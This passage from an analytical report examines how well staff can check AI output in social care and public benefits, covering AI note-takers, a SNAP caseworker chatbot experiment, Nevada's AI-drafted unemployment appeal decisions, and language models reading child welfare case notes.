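| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 |

A manager who measured the time saved while staff were skimming drafts would find a saving of 7.6 hours and conclude that four extra visits would fit. A social worker given those visits who then spent 20 minutes on each check would need about 3 hours and 40 minutes of overtime a week. If the manager had measured the saving with 20-minute checks, there would have been room for only two extra visits. The quality of checking during a pilot can therefore determine how much time staff have for checking afterwards.

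Two councils in the Ada Lovelace study show how much a council's reason for adopting the tool matters. One adopted it to reduce a backlog, and its social workers handled many more cases but still worked long hours and were disappointed with the quality of their contact with people. The other adopted it to improve work-life balance, and its staff were glad to finish at 5 p.m. Bruff also heard of junior managers who set a minimum number of people for staff to see each week now that they had the tool.

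This was not yet the usual pattern. Parker reports that most of the social workers interviewed could still decide how to use the time they saved, although one team leader expected that targets might change this. Morgan has ruled out using the saved time to give staff more cases. If Lipsky is right that agencies fill spare capacity with more cases, other councils may find it hard to keep to that position.

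*AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a government description of a drafting tool for inspectors, says that the time saved on writing could be used for either more evaluation or more reports. The choice affects oversight, because more reports mean more drafts to check.

### Who is responsible for the record

According to the Ada Lovelace study, quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers "assume full responsibility" for AI note-takers and could face professional or legal consequences for errors the software introduced. Social workers often have little training or guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*.

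There is a case for holding social workers responsible for AI-written records, because they were present at the conversation and people who must answer for a result tend to rely on software less. But holding them responsible does not give them time to check the records, and they cannot correct a fault in a language model. Green's warning about shifting blame to the official who approves a decision applies here too.

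Suppliers rely on social workers to approve the drafts. Bruff found that the companies all expected a social worker to review the draft, but there was little agreement about what a proper review involved. Some councils are considering software that would move text into the case system automatically, which would save time but remove a chance for the worker to reread the text while copying it. SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care* (2026) reports that suppliers say they offer support before a council buys a tool, and that successful adoption needs more than technical setup.

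The public also cares a lot about review. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and Salter ran an experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Participants read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI note-taker and checked the summary, or used one with no mention of a check. Opinions of the AI note-taker were much worse when the description did not mention a check. When it did, participants rated the process higher than manual notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating someone as a person.

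The experiment tested a description of checking rather than its quality, so a council could gain public trust by promising that a social worker reviews every record, even if the review takes two minutes. To deserve that trust, the council would have to say how long staff have for checking and what it found in a sample of their records.

Professional bodies have set out principles but few such details. BASW's *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025) tells social workers to check outputs carefully and use professional judgment, and warns that general-purpose tools are particularly prone to bias. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that BASW also says AI should free up time for work with people, not justify bigger caseloads or redundancies. The time calculation above supports this, since larger caseloads would take up the time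 needed for careful checking.

Social Work England, the regulator, has explored whether to go further. In a survey for its paper *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, 40 percent of 155 social workers said they had used AI with direction from their employer. The regulator's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* records a discussion in which some participants worried that detailed rules would date quickly and might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own use of AI. Some preferred broad principles, which will date less quickly but do not tell a social worker whether a two-minute check is acceptable before a court hearing.

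Councils differ on where they allow the tools. Some forbid them for statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity and work to protect people from abuse. Others allow them in statutory work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the draft. Some police forces ban them from meetings that social workers also attend. Banning the tools in the most serious cases limits the harm an error can do, but an ordinary case note may still become evidence if a family's situation worsens.

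The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators and councils to produce guidance for statutory work, and wants AI-generated records to be easy to identify. With a label, a judge or a new social worker would know to treat the wording with care, but would not know how well anyone had checked it. Scotland's AI policy framework for health and social care was due in March 2026. Morgan estimated that by then at least 25 Scottish councils were using AI note-takers.

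## Language-model assistants for benefits and child welfare staff

Caseworkers often ask an assistant about an eligibility rule because they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong reply harder to catch than an error in an AI-written note. The social worker who checks a note was usually present at the conversation it records. A randomized experiment in Los Angeles tested how well caseworkers cope with wrong replies.

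### Right and wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The topics came from errors that quality reviewers had found in real cases, so the questions were hard.

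A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers generated the suggestions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and experts helped select the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. The researchers also fixed how many wrong suggestions each person would see, so the results do not depend much on the models' age.

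| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers did better on average with suggestions, even poor ones, but an individual wrong suggestion made them much less likely to answer correctly. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw wrong suggestions, caseworkers without help were right 38 percent of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5 percent.

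Correct suggestions helped caseworkers most on hard questions, raising their accuracy from 22 to 68 percent. On easy questions, caseworkers working alone were 75 percent accurate, and correct suggestions added only about 10 points. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on these questions by about two thirds. One wrong suggestion therefore cancelled the benefit of at least four correct ones, so an assistant would have to be right more than about 80 percent of the time to improve accuracy on easy questions. This estimate rests on only four questions.

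The override gap between wrong and right suggestions was probably small. On the 35 questions, caseworkers rejected about 27 percent of the correct suggestions. Their rejection rate for wrong ones is less clear, because some people who rejected a wrong suggestion probably chose another wrong answer. But caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones.

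Gosciak and colleagues worry more about the good advice that caseworkers ignored. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. The researchers call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust. More trust would have raised average scores, since someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was 85 percent accurate would have scored 85 percent. But it would also have led caseworkers to misinform some clients whom they would have advised correctly on their own.

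Human review therefore made the answers from the better chatbots less accurate. However, the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so they had to check the answers from memory. They do not seem to have spent extra time on checking, since they took a median of about 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 seconds in the control group. The experiment is good evidence about quick review from memory, but it does not show how well caseworkers could review answers with the rules in front of them.

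### Checking an answer against the rules

The experiment grew out of a chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, built for Los Angeles caseworkers. The chatbot answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a set of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent when it had to write answers instead of choosing them, which is closer to how staff would use it.

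Nava's chatbot, unlike the suggestions in the experiment, gives caseworkers something to check. It draws on vetted documents and, according to Nava PBC, supports its answers with direct quotations. Reading a 150-word quotation at 250 words a minute would take 36 seconds, which would roughly double the time participants in the experiment spent on a question. Searching the rest of the manual for an exception would take longer, and the manuals require a college reading level. Gosciak and colleagues are still studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

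*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations. The evaluators came from Nava and the universities behind the experiment. About 65 percent of the caseworkers used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Offices that handled clients quickly used it more than those with long-term cases. The evaluators estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent, but this figure appears to come from the experiment, not from answers given to real clients.

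Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests newer models on SNAP, using 459 scenarios from across the country and marking criteria that policy experts validated. On October 12, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9 percent. This score is not comparable with the 85 percent for Nava's chatbot, because the newer test is not multiple choice and covers many states' rules.

Vals AI also tested how web search and a conversation with a simulated client affected the models' scores. The models averaged 28.2 percent when they had to answer a single question without searching the web. The average rose to 32.7 percent with web search, 52.7 percent with the conversation, and 58.4 percent with both. A caseworker who types one short question may therefore get a poor answer because they left out a necessary detail.

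The models struggled most with local office procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combined several rules. Caseworkers may spot mistakes about their own office's procedures, but they are less likely to notice an outdated rule if they learned the same one. Claude Opus 5 also took about 30 minutes per question, too long for a client to wait at a desk. Vals AI tested the models without caseworkers, so the scores do not show whether staff catch more of the errors that newer models make.

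### Nevada's draft appeal decisions

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) plans to use a Google model for a more consequential task, drafting decisions on unemployment appeals. The pandemic had left the department with more than 40,000 appeals waiting by 2023, and few of its referees had the legal knowledge to decide them. By September 2024 it had reduced the backlog to under 5,000, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. It did so without the tool, which was then still months from its planned launch.

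Under the new process, a referee still holds a hearing by video. The model then compares the transcript and evidence with a database of state law and earlier appeals, and drafts a decision for the referee to sign or revise. This gives claimants more protection than Michigan's automated fraud findings did, because the referee hears from them before the software drafts anything.

The referee is also better placed to find errors than the caseworkers in Los Angeles were, because the referee attended the hearing and can consult the transcript, the evidence and the law. In tests, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents, though DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says the department has fixed both problems. A referee can look up a cited law quickly, but noticing that the draft has ignored a document takes more work because it requires comparing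 the draft with all the evidence.

DETR's estimates of how long a decision takes with AI have changed. In 2024 it said a decision took three hours on average by hand and five minutes with AI, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five. By March 2026, a spokesperson was saying review could add 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

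If drafting takes five minutes and review takes 10 to 30, a decision that takes three hours by hand would take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool. But the simplest decisions take only 10 minutes by hand, so the tool would slow them down. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the state would save time only if the review was "very cursory". That is probably true of simple appeals but not of long ones.

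The problem with long appeals is instead the time needed to read the transcript. Stanfield said a hearing can last five hours. At the speaking and reading speeds assumed for social work visits in the previous section, the transcript would take three hours to read, so a referee with 30 minutes could read no more than a sixth of it. The referee would have to rely on memory for the rest, and that memory would be more reliable the same afternoon than three weeks later.

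The process may also discourage referees from disagreeing with the model. Sewell told Gizmodo that when a referee rejects a recommendation, DETR will investigate the discrepancy. This could help DETR find faults in the model, but referees might see it as scrutiny of their own work, as some Allegheny County staff did when managers tracked overrides. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, argues that referees who often reject drafts will become known as the bottleneck.

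Review by referees matters more because courts have limited power to correct factual errors. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that on questions of fact, a district court cannot replace a referee's judgment with its own. If a referee signs a decision containing a hallucinated fact, the claimant may be unable to get it overturned.

Published accounts differ on when the tool came into use. Nevada DETR's 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, says the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent, and Route Fifty described it as already operating that May. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that DETR had been testing it on old appeals and expected to start using it within weeks, so the earlier figures may describe tests. The later opinion piece says DETR has introduced the tool, but nobody appears to have published accuracy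 figures for live appeals or said which Google model the tool uses.

The only public accuracy standard is the contract's requirement that nine out of ten of the tool's decisions be correct in the judgment of state workers. At that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 60 of them and introduced no errors into the correct drafts, 40 people or employers would still get a wrong decision. DETR would need to measure the error rate of referees working alone to know whether that is better or worse. It could use old appeals to give referees some drafts with known errors and record how many they caught in 10 minutes and in 30.

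### Language models that read case notes

Checking a model's output is harder when the model draws on years of case notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how university researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They wanted to see whether language models could track a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, such as a parent learning to control their anger.

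The researchers used BERTopic, which groups texts by theme, to compare the plans with caseworkers' notes. They then used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, to identify which notes were relevant to the plan's goals and which themes they contained. They ran both tools locally because the records were sensitive. People also labeled notes by hand so the researchers could assess the model's answers.

Moon and colleagues conclude that the tools could help caseworkers notice progress or gaps in their work with a family. But the tools failed to detect case trajectories that take social work training to recognize, which practitioners most wanted help with. For example, a model might easily find a note that a father had attended an anger management class, but it would have more difficulty judging from scattered remarks whether his children had stopped being afraid of him.

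A caseworker can check whether one note concerns a goal by reading the note, but the model's labels can also feed into a score for the whole family. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to label 37,201 notes about 583 Toronto families. They calculated

risk score = 1 − (notes showing progress towards goals ÷ all notes)

Families had an average of about 64 notes each, so checking one family's score would take more than two hours at two minutes a note. The score also depends on how caseworkers write. If 12 of a family's 20 notes show progress, its score is 0.40. Adding five notes about scheduling raises the score to 0.52, although nothing has changed for the family.

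The researchers used these scores to study how agencies ration help, and they argue that a more accurate ranking can widen the gap between groups. In their model, the ratio *D* between two groups' chances of selection grows roughly as

*D* ∝ exp(*t* × *ρ* × Δ)

where *t* is the cut-off score for getting help, *ρ* is how accurately the scores rank people and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risks. Suppose one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, and the agency helps only people at least two standard deviations above the other group's average. Under the researchers' full model, the first group's members are about 1.8 times as likely to get help when *ρ* is 0.5, and 2.9 times as likely when it is 1. The wider gap may be justified if the first group really needs more help. If the measure of risk is flawed, however, a better model will reproduce the flaw more consistently,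 and a caseworker checking one family's notes will not see it.

Both Toronto papers used Llama 3.1, so they do not show how well newer models would do. A stronger model might read the notes more accurately, but it could not recover an observation that the caseworker never wrote down.

### Assessments and plans for inexperienced staff

Language models can also suggest what a worker should do next. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed after workshops with 27 practitioners in a Southeast Asian country. It used GPT-4 Turbo to turn rough notes into standard reports, assess a client's risks and strengths, and propose a plan for helping them. In May 2024, another 24 practitioners tried it with anonymized files from their own recent cases.

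For reports, participants could compare the output with their own notes and knowledge of the client. Several said they could copy and paste the text directly. One noticed that the tool had misunderstood a client's nickname and was happy to correct such mistakes by hand.

Assessments and plans were harder to check. Junior staff particularly liked the suggestions for unfamiliar work. One, who had no formal training in cognitive behavioral therapy, said the tool gave an idea of where to start on a plan that used it. A worker without that training can check whether the plan fits the client's circumstances but may not know whether it is sound therapy. In the earlier workshops, participants had worried that less experienced staff would follow poor suggestions without realizing they were poor, and some senior staff feared that juniors would lose the ability to think critically.

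Supervisors also thought the tool would help junior workers, and a supervisor with the right training could catch a bad plan. The sessions lasted only 45 to 60 minutes and collected opinions. They did not measure how many errors anyone missed, test a newer model, or show how much extra time supervisors would need if every junior worker started bringing them AI-generated plans.
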